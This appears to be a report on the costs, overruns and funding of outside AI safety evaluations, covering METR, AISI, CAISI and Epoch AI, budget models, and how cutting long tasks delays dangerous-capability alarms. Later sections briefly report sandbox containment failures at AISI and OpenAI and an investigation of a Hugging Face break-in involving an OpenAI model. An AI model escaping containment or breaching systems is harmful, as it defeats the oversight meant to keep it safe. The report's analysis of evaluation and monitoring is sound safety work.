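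Of the four rows that give both figures in money, only the Lyptus row documents an overrun. The other three are close to plan or below it, but a token cap is a limit rather than a forecast, and nobody stopped the optstop tests early. Counting rows would therefore give a meaningless overrun rate.

However, *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* lists many agent tests where the cheapest setup cost less than $10 for the whole benchmark.

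### Which evaluations get written up

Evaluators have little reason to write about the schedule of a re-run that takes the expected eight days, but they have a lesson to share when a sandbox fails or an engineer loses a month. Published accounts therefore make overruns look more common than they are.

Other evaluations go unreported because something went wrong or because the results are sensitive. Of the 16 uplift studies that Paskov and colleagues discussed with practitioners, nine had been published, four were under review and three were not expected to appear because of commercial or security concerns. If three of the nine published studies had gone over budget, the rate for all 16 could be from 19% (3/16) to 63% (10/16), depending on how many of the seven unpublished studies also did. Even this group probably underrepresents abandoned work, because the researchers looked for people who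 had run a study or were running one. METR made a welcome exception by publishing its unreliable productivity results.

These biases can be very large. Suppose 20 of 100 evaluations overran. If evaluators wrote up 10 of the overruns and 4 of the others, 71% of the published cases would be overruns. If they wrote up 2 of the overruns and 20 of the others, the figure would be 9%. Readers could not tell from the published cases which had happened.

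Some overruns may also be hidden in another organisation's accounts. Arcadia Impact is the nonprofit that manages the Inspect Evals collection of tests under contract to AISI. In a funding request on Manifund, it put the work it had delivered at about £110,000, though it could not separate this exactly from related work, and said that in many cases it had paid contractors from its own budget. AISI's payments alone would therefore understate what the work cost, though this doesn't prove an overrun.

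### What software projects show

The published record is much better for software projects. *The Empirical Reality of IT Project Cost Overruns* (Flyvbjerg, Budzier and colleagues, 2022) covers 5,392 IT projects completed between 2002 and 2014, with both estimated and actual costs for 4,677 of them.

The median project cost exactly what its planners had estimated, and underruns were about as common as overruns. But the average project cost 1.8 times its estimate, because a few far exceeded theirs. In the most extreme case, a job budgeted at $1,500 cost $425,000.

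In 495 projects, or about 11%, the cost was more than twice the estimate. Flyvbjerg and colleagues found that these large overruns follow a power law with an exponent of 2.3. For a cost ratio *x* of 2 or more, this means

P(actual / planned > x) ≈ 0.11 × (x / 2)^−1.3

Under this formula, about 5% of projects cost more than 3.6 times their estimate, and 1.3% cost more than ten times. The 11% that cost more than twice their estimate would average about 8.7 times it and account for roughly half of the overall average of 1.8. The rest would cost almost exactly their estimate on average. If anything, the formula understates how often extreme overruns happen, since more projects exceeded ten times their estimate than it predicts.

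However, Moløkken and Jørgensen, in *A Review of Surveys on Software Effort Estimation*, found that 60–80% of projects ran over on effort or schedule, and that average overruns were 30–40%. InfoQ's *What We Do and Don't Know about Software Development Effort Estimation* puts the average overrun at around 30%, with little improvement since the 1980s.

Sample size may explain part of the gap between the averages. Most of the earlier studies that Flyvbjerg and colleagues list covered fewer than 200 projects. If 1.3% of projects exceed ten times their estimate, a sample of 50 has about an even chance of containing none. Adding one project at ten times its estimate would raise that sample's average overrun by about 18 percentage points. Sample size doesn't explain why the surveys found overruns in a larger share of projects. That may be because they counted effort and schedule as well as cost.

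The large data set has selection problems too. About half of it came from companies, and only 29 of the 367 that the researchers contacted agreed to share data. The researchers also left out terminated projects. They think both problems make the record look better than it should.

A biased figure can spread widely before anyone checks it. In 1994, the Standish Group, a consultancy, reported an average software cost overrun of 189%. Governments cited the number, and companies used it to judge their own projects. Jørgensen and Moløkken later argued in *How Large Are Software Cost Overruns?* that there was good reason to doubt it. A figure for safety evaluations could mislead funders in the same way if it were drawn from the cases that happened to become public.

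Software studies may also count scope growth as overrun. *How Common Is Cost Overrun and Cost Growth?*, an appendix on project costs, argues that a final cost above the approved budget is an overrun even if the client got something better than planned. By that rule, Lyptus spent 2.8 times its original budget. With scope growth separated out, the figure is 1.23 times. Comparisons between evaluations and software projects need to apply the same rule to both.

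### Can evaluators borrow the software record?

Reference-class forecasting means estimating a project's cost from the outcomes of similar past projects. The planner collects those outcomes and works out where the new project is likely to fall among them, without trying to predict which particular thing will go wrong. *From Nobel Prize to Project Management* (2013) traces the method to Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky's research on errors in human judgement.

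A five-step version in *Delusion and Deception in Large Infrastructure Projects* (2013) also has the planner make an intuitive estimate and then move it toward the group's average, because such estimates tend to be optimistic. A simple way to do this is

corrected estimate = m + r × (e − m)

where *m* is the group's average, *e* is the planner's own estimate, and *r*, between 0 and 1, is how well such estimates have predicted outcomes before. Suppose a planner expects the illustrative $10,000 re-run to finish on budget, so *e* is 1. If similar projects average 1.3 times their budgets and *r* is 0.4, the corrected ratio is 1.18 and the estimate becomes $11,800.

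Budgeting for the average gives little protection against rare, very large overruns, so the planner can instead choose an acceptable risk of running out of money. If costs followed the software record, a budget of $10,000 would be enough about half the time. Reducing the risk to 11% would take $20,000, and reducing it to 5% would take about $36,000. Even $36,000 would not cover the illustrative re-run that needed a new sandbox and cost $50,000. About 3% of software projects exceed their estimates by at least as large a factor as that re-run did.

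Whether these percentages apply to safety evaluations depends on the kind of work. Building a sandbox, a cyber range or a test harness is a software project, so the software record is a reasonable starting point. Flyvbjerg and colleagues propose that extreme overruns occur because a fault in one component forces changes in others that depend on it, and they showed in a simulation that this could produce a similar pattern of overruns. Their explanation also fits evaluations, since a faulty grading tool can force an evaluator to repeat both the runs and the review.

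Evaluations are often much smaller than IT projects, whose median estimate was $700,000. But Flyvbjerg and colleagues found no significant difference in how often small and large projects had extreme overruns, so a small budget does not guarantee a small percentage overrun.

The comparison with software projects is weaker for repeated evaluations. METR has run its time-horizon evaluation on dozens of models, so its past schedules would predict how long the next run will take far better than a record of payroll and supply-chain systems would. A laboratory trial is more like a medical trial than a software project, because recruitment and failed experiments can matter more than code. Old cases also go out of date faster in AI. Software overruns did not change significantly in size over 13 years, while agents have outgrown sandboxes and tests within months.

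Despite these differences, it seems better to use the software record for the software parts of an evaluation than to assume that no other project is a useful guide. *Top Ten Behavioral Biases in Project Management* (2022) calls that assumption uniqueness bias and cites research finding that managers who see their projects as unique perform significantly worse. Evaluators can replace the software record as they collect their own.

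### What evaluators would need to publish

About half of the data that Flyvbjerg and colleagues used exists because US law requires federal agencies to submit cost estimates for IT projects and then report what they spent. The researchers obtained records of 2,653 projects through freedom of information requests, without relying on the agencies to volunteer their successes or failures. Safety evaluators could create something similar by registering every evaluation before the first run and recording:

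- the question, the models, and the number of tasks and repeats;
- the planned money, staff hours and finishing date, with infrastructure, runs and review listed separately;
- the actual figures under the same headings, including work that another organisation paid for;
- each change of scope, with its date, reason and expected cost;
- whether the evaluator finished, replaced or abandoned the evaluation.

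If scope changes were dated, readers could calculate an overrun with and without scope growth. Separate headings for compute, engineering and people would show which of them caused the overrun. If each record took an evaluator an hour, at $100 an hour, it would add 1% to the cost of a $10,000 evaluation.

Evaluators who can't reveal a client or a budget could give the figures to a trusted third party, which would publish only each evaluation's type and its ratio of actual to planned cost. If ten evaluators each contributed ten consecutive evaluations, the third party would have 100 cases. The overrun rate from those cases would be somewhat less precise than one from 100 unrelated evaluations, because an organisation that plans badly once may well do so again.

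## What overruns do to the budgets of outside evaluators

Nobody can yet say how often safety evaluations exceed their plans, but tax filings, grant lists and government budgets show how much money outside evaluators have. For several of them, a single large trial or test suite would take a sizeable share of a year's funding.

### How much money evaluators have

METR spent $8.2 million in 2024, about half of it on pay, according to ProPublica's summary of its tax filing, *Model Evaluation And Threat Research*. It received $13.6 million, almost all in donations, and ended the year with net assets of $5.4 million, enough for about eight months at its 2024 rate of spending.

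METR can now afford much more than it could in 2024. In November 2025, it was seeking about $5 million for each of its three main lines of research in 2026. By August 2026, according to METR's *Updates*, it had raised around $71 million in commitments in six months. Donors often spread commitments over several years, so this isn't an annual budget.

*Funders* lists the larger donations to Epoch AI, which runs FrontierMath and other benchmarks. Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, gave it $600,000 for computing in July 2026 and $22.7 million in general support in October. The computing grant would pay for 60,000 runs at $10 each, the average cost of AISI's long cyber runs. At the higher of the two estimates for week-long tasks, it would pay for only 500 runs, enough for one model to attempt 100 tasks five times each.

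Government institutes' budgets also differ in size. The UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) plans to give AISI £60 million a year from 2026/27 to 2029/30, down from £66 million in 2025/26. In the US, *House Letter FY27 NIST CAISI Funding* (2026), a request from members of Congress, puts CAISI's allocation for fiscal year 2026 at $10 million. Federal Budget IQ's *FY26 Appropriations Tech Funding in Commerce Justice and Science Bill* quotes the official wording as "up to" $10 million, which sets a maximum but no guaranteed minimum. NIST's *Budget Updates and Discussion* (2026) includes a plan to raise CAISI's funding from $11 million to $28 million in 2027.

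The table compares these sums with the Active Site laboratory trial and with LAB-Bench, the biology question set. It assumes $1.30 to the pound.

| Budget | Amount | Trial ($1.9 million) as a share | LAB-Bench ($2.9 million) as a share |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR's spending, 2024 | $8.2 million | 23% | 35% |
| CAISI, 2026 | up to $10 million | 19% | 29% |
| CAISI, planned for 2027 | $28 million | 7% | 10% |
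| AISI, each year from 2026/27 | £60 million | 2% | 4% |
| Epoch AI's computing grant, July 2026 | $600,000 | 317% | 483% |

If the trial had cost twice as much, AISI could probably have found the extra money, but METR would have had to spend more than a third of its 2024 year-end assets. None of these organisations can devote its whole budget to tests. AISI, for example, also funds outside research through more than £15 million in grants.

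### Who pays for outside evaluations

*Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* traces every evaluation cited in 75 system cards to the organisation that ran it and that organisation's funders. Developers ran 68% of the 519 evaluations internally, which leaves about 166, or roughly two per card. The same outside evaluators recur across developers, and some receive money from developers whose models they help evaluate. Their funding comes from a small set of philanthropic, corporate and government sources and is significantly more concentrated than would be expected by chance.

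The map can include only what evaluators and funders disclose. It also counts a short question set and an eight-week laboratory trial as one evaluation each, so the 68% figure doesn't measure the developers' share of the money or the work.

Epoch AI is an example of concentrated funding. Coefficient Giving provided about $48 million of the roughly $50 million in donations for which Epoch AI publishes amounts. Epoch AI also earns money from contracts, including some with Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI.

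An evaluator with one main funder depends on that funder's timetable. *Who Funds the Watchdogs*, a newsletter article based on tax filings, reports that revenue at Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies AI safety methods, fell from $10 million in 2023 to $22,060 in 2024. Redwood spent $2.9 million in 2024. Part of the fall may be an accounting effect, since nonprofits can record all of a multi-year grant in the year they receive it. Redwood kept working by drawing on its assets, which fell from $12 million to $6.5 million in two years. An organisation without such assets would have had to stop, even if every project had been on budget.

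### What developers supply free

METR has not accepted funding from AI companies and refuses donations that employees of frontier AI companies make or direct. It says independent funding lets it choose the most promising research and helps keep that research accurate. In *FYI*, an earlier fundraising post, METR was willing to accept donations from individual employees other than senior decision-makers, as long as those donations made up less than half of its funding.

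METR accepts model access and "significant free tokens" from developers. It doesn't publish their value, but the prices in earlier sections give some idea of it. A time-horizon evaluation has about 1,000 runs. At $10 per run, the tokens for one model would cost $10,000, which METR could easily pay. At $168 per run, the amount GPT-6.2 Astra needed to solve AISI's hardest cyber range, they would cost $168,000. If every task took a person a week and each run cost $1,200, they would cost $1.2 million, about 15% of METR's spending in 2024. METR would therefore find it harder to do without free tokens as tasks get longer.

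*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) objects that accepting free tokens is much like accepting cash, because tokens are the main product AI companies sell. METR's earlier post listed free access among its conflicting incentives. The objection seems strongest for the ongoing access that several companies give METR for general research. Only the developer can provide access to an unreleased model, so an evaluator who paid for every token would still need the developer's permission.

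Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, told Axios that because companies give evaluators access voluntarily, "you have to stay on their good side". *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) describes a wider dependence, in which the leading companies largely control what evaluators assess, who tests, who pays and what the public learns.

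Developers have practical reasons for limiting outside tests. The Frontier Model Forum argues that few organisations can do this work rigorously and securely, and that repeating a developer's full set of tests takes substantial time and computing. It says assessors more often repeat only results that are surprising, critical to safety or close to a danger threshold. This saves money for both sides, but if the developer chooses which results to repeat, nobody outside checks the rest.

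Evaluators have started to negotiate as a group. According to *Frontier AI Auditing*, they founded the AI Evaluator Forum in December 2025 to coordinate on shared standards. The minimum conditions they have proposed, described in *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026), cover access to models, pay that depends on results, and when an evaluator should withdraw over a conflict of interest.

### Where the money comes from when a test overruns

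Suppose an evaluator has $100,000 for ten of the illustrative $10,000 re-runs, and the first one turns out to need a new sandbox that costs $40,000. The evaluator could cancel four of the ten evaluations. Or it could keep all ten and do three repeats of each task instead of five, which would save 40% of the cost of runs and review, or $4,000 per evaluation.

With three repeats instead of five, the chance of seeing an ability that appears in 10% of runs falls from 41% to 27%.

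The overrun is also harder to absorb if it comes late. If the sandbox fails before the ninth evaluation, only $20,000 is left, and cancelling both remaining evaluations would not pay for the repair.

METR's published results have gaps of this kind, though it doesn't attribute them to overruns. METR says its capacity is limited, so it may publish a model's measurements some time after release or skip the model. Before its November update, its results page listed Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.5 as recent models without time horizons.

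Replacing an outgrown test can also take a long time. METR added its notice about the 16-hour limit in May 2026. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues published a new round of METR's capability evaluations on 20 November, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026). Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the update added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. One of the open-ended tasks asked models to design new AI evaluations. METR's staff judged none of the designs useful, so for now, at least, evaluators can't save money by having a model design the next test.

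Extra money doesn't help if the developer limits time or access. Some testers told Axios that they used to get weeks with a model before release and now get days. Researchers often share a single connection with other testers and quickly reach its usage cap.

Suppose 1,000 runs use 10 million tokens each, and the developer allows 10 million tokens a minute. An evaluator with sole use of the connection could finish in about 17 hours. If five testers shared it equally, the same runs would take about three and a half days. A five-day window would leave no time to repeat the runs after a fault, and little time to read the transcripts. The evaluator would have to test less or publish after the release.

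### How dropping hard tasks delays a warning

Long tasks cost the most to run, so evaluators can save money quickly by dropping them. But this can delay the discovery that a model has crossed a danger threshold. *On Forecasting Lags in AI Risk Evaluation* (Bova, 2025) models this delay.

Bova used Kwa and colleagues' data to project time horizons from 2025 to 2030, with the horizon doubling roughly every seven months. In the same data, when a task took humans twice as long, running a model on it typically cost twice as much. Bova's ideal test covers every length from tasks the model passes 90% of the time to tasks it passes 10% of the time.

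Let *x* be the base-2 logarithm of a task's human time in seconds, so that adding 1 to *x* doubles the length. The relative cost of a task is

c(x) = 2^(x/d)

where *d* is the number of doublings in length that double the cost, which Bova estimates at about 1. If a test has *r* tasks per doubling, from a lower limit *b* to an upper limit *u*, its total cost is

C = (r × d / ln 2) × (2^(u/d) − 2^(b/d))

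When the budget *R* is smaller than *C*, the evaluator in the model drops the longest tasks first. The new upper limit is

u_new = d × log₂(R × ln 2 / (r × d) + 2^(b/d))

If *R* is a share *f* of the full cost and *d* is 1, this simplifies to

2^(u_new) = f × 2^u + (1 − f) × 2^b

The second term is small unless the budget cut is severe, so halving the budget roughly halves the length of the longest task, which removes one doubling.

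A test for a model with a 16-hour time horizon might use tasks from 1 to 256 hours long, with five tasks per doubling. Five of the 40 tasks would take more than 128 hours each, and those five would use half the budget. Dropping them seems like good value, because the evaluator keeps 88% of the tasks for 50% of the money.

The damage depends on how the evaluator turns the results into a warning. One method is a weighted score, which gives more points for harder tasks. Here, tasks are grouped by doublings in length, and the success rate counts for one point in the shortest group and eight in the longest. If the danger threshold is a 16-hour horizon, a model exactly at the threshold would score 13.3 out of 36 on the full test, so the evaluator sets the alarm at 13.3.

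The next table shows what happens if the evaluator keeps that alarm while cutting the budget. It simplifies Bova's model by keeping the tasks the same as AI models improve.

| Budget | Longest task | Tasks left | Highest possible score | Score at the threshold | Delay of the alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 256 hours | 40 | 36 | 13.3 | None |
| Half | about 128 hours | 35 | 28 | 12.2 | about 2 months |
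| Quarter | about 65 hours | 30 | 21 | 10.8 | about 7 months |
| Eighth | about 33 hours | 25 | 15 | 9.0 | about 22 months |
| Sixteenth | about 17 hours | 20 | 10 | 6.8 | No alarm at all |

The model earns no points on the missing tasks, so it sets off the alarm only after its capability has passed the threshold. With a sixteenth of the budget, even a perfect model scores only 10.

METR's time-horizon method, by contrast, measures only the task length at which the fitted curve crosses 50%. A sixteenth of the budget leaves four groups of tasks, and a model at the threshold would pass about 87%, 80%, 70% and 57% of the tasks in them. A curve through those points reaches 50% at about 16 hours, so the evaluator can still detect on time when a model crosses the threshold.

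Bova's simulations showed the same pattern. The threshold was 2²⁰ seconds, about 12 days of continuous work or seven 40-hour weeks. With METR's method, the detection rate rose steeply around the threshold even after large budget cuts. The weighted score worked well only with close to a full budget. With less, it detected the crossing late, and it missed the crossing more often as the budget shrank.

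Bova, Di Stefano and Han also found, using an earlier model in *Quantifying detection rates for dangerous capabilities* (2024), that threshold crossings can go unnoticed when testing becomes sparse. They assumed that tests caught only a tenth of dangers above a certain level of ability, perhaps because evaluators could not afford new tests. The chance of missing the crossing altogether was about 10% in one scenario and 40% in another.

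The 2025 simulations probably overstate how well METR's method works. Bova's simulated models all follow the kind of curve that the method fits, and they share one slope, whereas the slopes in the real data varied considerably. Finding the 50% point from easier tasks alone is harder with real models, as METR's 16-hour notice showed. The method also needs a human completion time for every task, so an evaluator who adopts it because of a small budget may have to pay for a human baseline first.

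The effect of a budget cut also depends on how cost is assumed to grow with task length. Each halving of the budget removes *d* doublings of task length. If token use grows with the 0.7th power of task length, the lower end of AISI's fitted range, *d* is about 1.4 and budget cuts shorten the test faster. Bova also leaves out staff budgets, research time and the time available before release, and suggests adding them. For many outside evaluators, these may be tighter limits than the cost of runs.

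### Ways to pay for the unexpected

The simplest protection against overruns is to hold a reserve, and evaluators would tie up less money by sharing one. Suppose ten evaluators each have an independent 10% chance of needing an extra $40,000 this year. If each keeps its own reserve, together they set aside $400,000. A shared reserve of $120,000 would cover three of them, and the chance that more than three would need it is about 1.3%.

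That calculation assumes that evaluators' overruns are independent. But a jump in model ability can make many sandboxes unsafe at once, and AISI and OpenAI both discovered containment failures in July 2026. A shared reserve would need to be considerably larger to cover such a month. The software-project record also suggests that a few overruns could far exceed $40,000.

Funders could pay for infrastructure separately, so that the first evaluation to need a new tool doesn't bear its whole cost. Other organisations can then use the tool too, as with Hawk, which METR released openly. But the evaluator may not be free to spend a separate grant on anything else. If Epoch AI had to rebuild a sandbox, for instance, a grant for computing might not cover the engineers' salaries. General support is more flexible, but it gives the funder less assurance that the infrastructure will get built.

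Developers could also pay into a common fund. Koivula and Tlaie (2025), in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*, propose that each company contribute 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI. They put this at about $10–50 million for a top company, so even the low end would exceed METR's total spending in 2024. An independent nonprofit would run the fund and choose and pay the assessors. Koivula and Tlaie want to avoid a repeat of Enron, whose auditor earned millions in consulting fees from the company and overlooked signs of fraud.

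They acknowledge that competitors who pool money may raise antitrust concerns, and that someone has to define who qualifies as an independent assessor. They would also rotate assessors who work with a single company, to prevent dependence. Rotation adds work, because each new team has to learn the developer's interfaces and repeat some of the setup. A levy on capital spending would also collect little from developers that rent their computers. And if contributions were voluntary, a company that disliked the results could stop paying.

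Thurnherr and colleagues distinguish between governments developing evaluations themselves, working with contractors and giving grants to third parties. METR already receives donations from AISI and has a small contract with the European AI Office. Public money makes evaluators less dependent on developers and philanthropists, but it comes with political priorities. NIST says CAISI's planned expansion is meant to speed up innovation, the adoption of American AI abroad and American dominance over foreign competitors. AISI's budget is steadier, but it stays at £60 million for four years while the cost of testing the newest models may keep rising.

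Some evaluators now work inside the developers' offices, which addresses the problem of access more directly than any of the funding schemes. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) recommends giving them access comparable to that of employees who do similar work. Evaluators who already know the systems and have agreed terms can investigate an incident sooner and follow up an unexpected finding without renegotiating access.

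The early trials were small. In March 2026, one METR researcher spent three weeks testing some of Anthropic's systems for monitoring its own AI agents. That summer, METR and Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI investigating the Hugging Face break-in. They could not question the model involved, and they had so much material that they had to rely on often unreliable AI agents for substantial parts of the analysis.

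In October, Anthropic gave six METR employees access to its internal AI tools. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), the company supplies their equipment and workspace and can require them to redact certain sensitive findings. A month earlier, Gyges had argued that METR could not be a meaningful check on Anthropic, partly because the company could withdraw access at any time. To address some of these problems, Charnock and colleagues propose agreed access rights, evaluators' control over their own reports, and a route for taking serious concerns to the company's board or, eventually, a government body. Those terms would make findings harder to ignore, but the developer could still end the arrangement unless the terms were legally binding.

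Embedding also takes up staff, who are hard for METR to recruit. In its earlier fundraising post, METR called hiring excellent researchers and engineers its central constraint, and said that fundraising limited its recruitment because AI companies pay so much. Gyges cites a figure of about 35 METR employees. A team of six would be 17% of that staff, and teams of the same size at four companies would need 24 people. Charnock and colleagues suggest standard contracts and dedicated company contacts to reduce the work, but they expect embedded assessments to slow or displace other projects. An evaluator that embeds more of its staff may therefore have fewer people to build new tests or repair existing ones.
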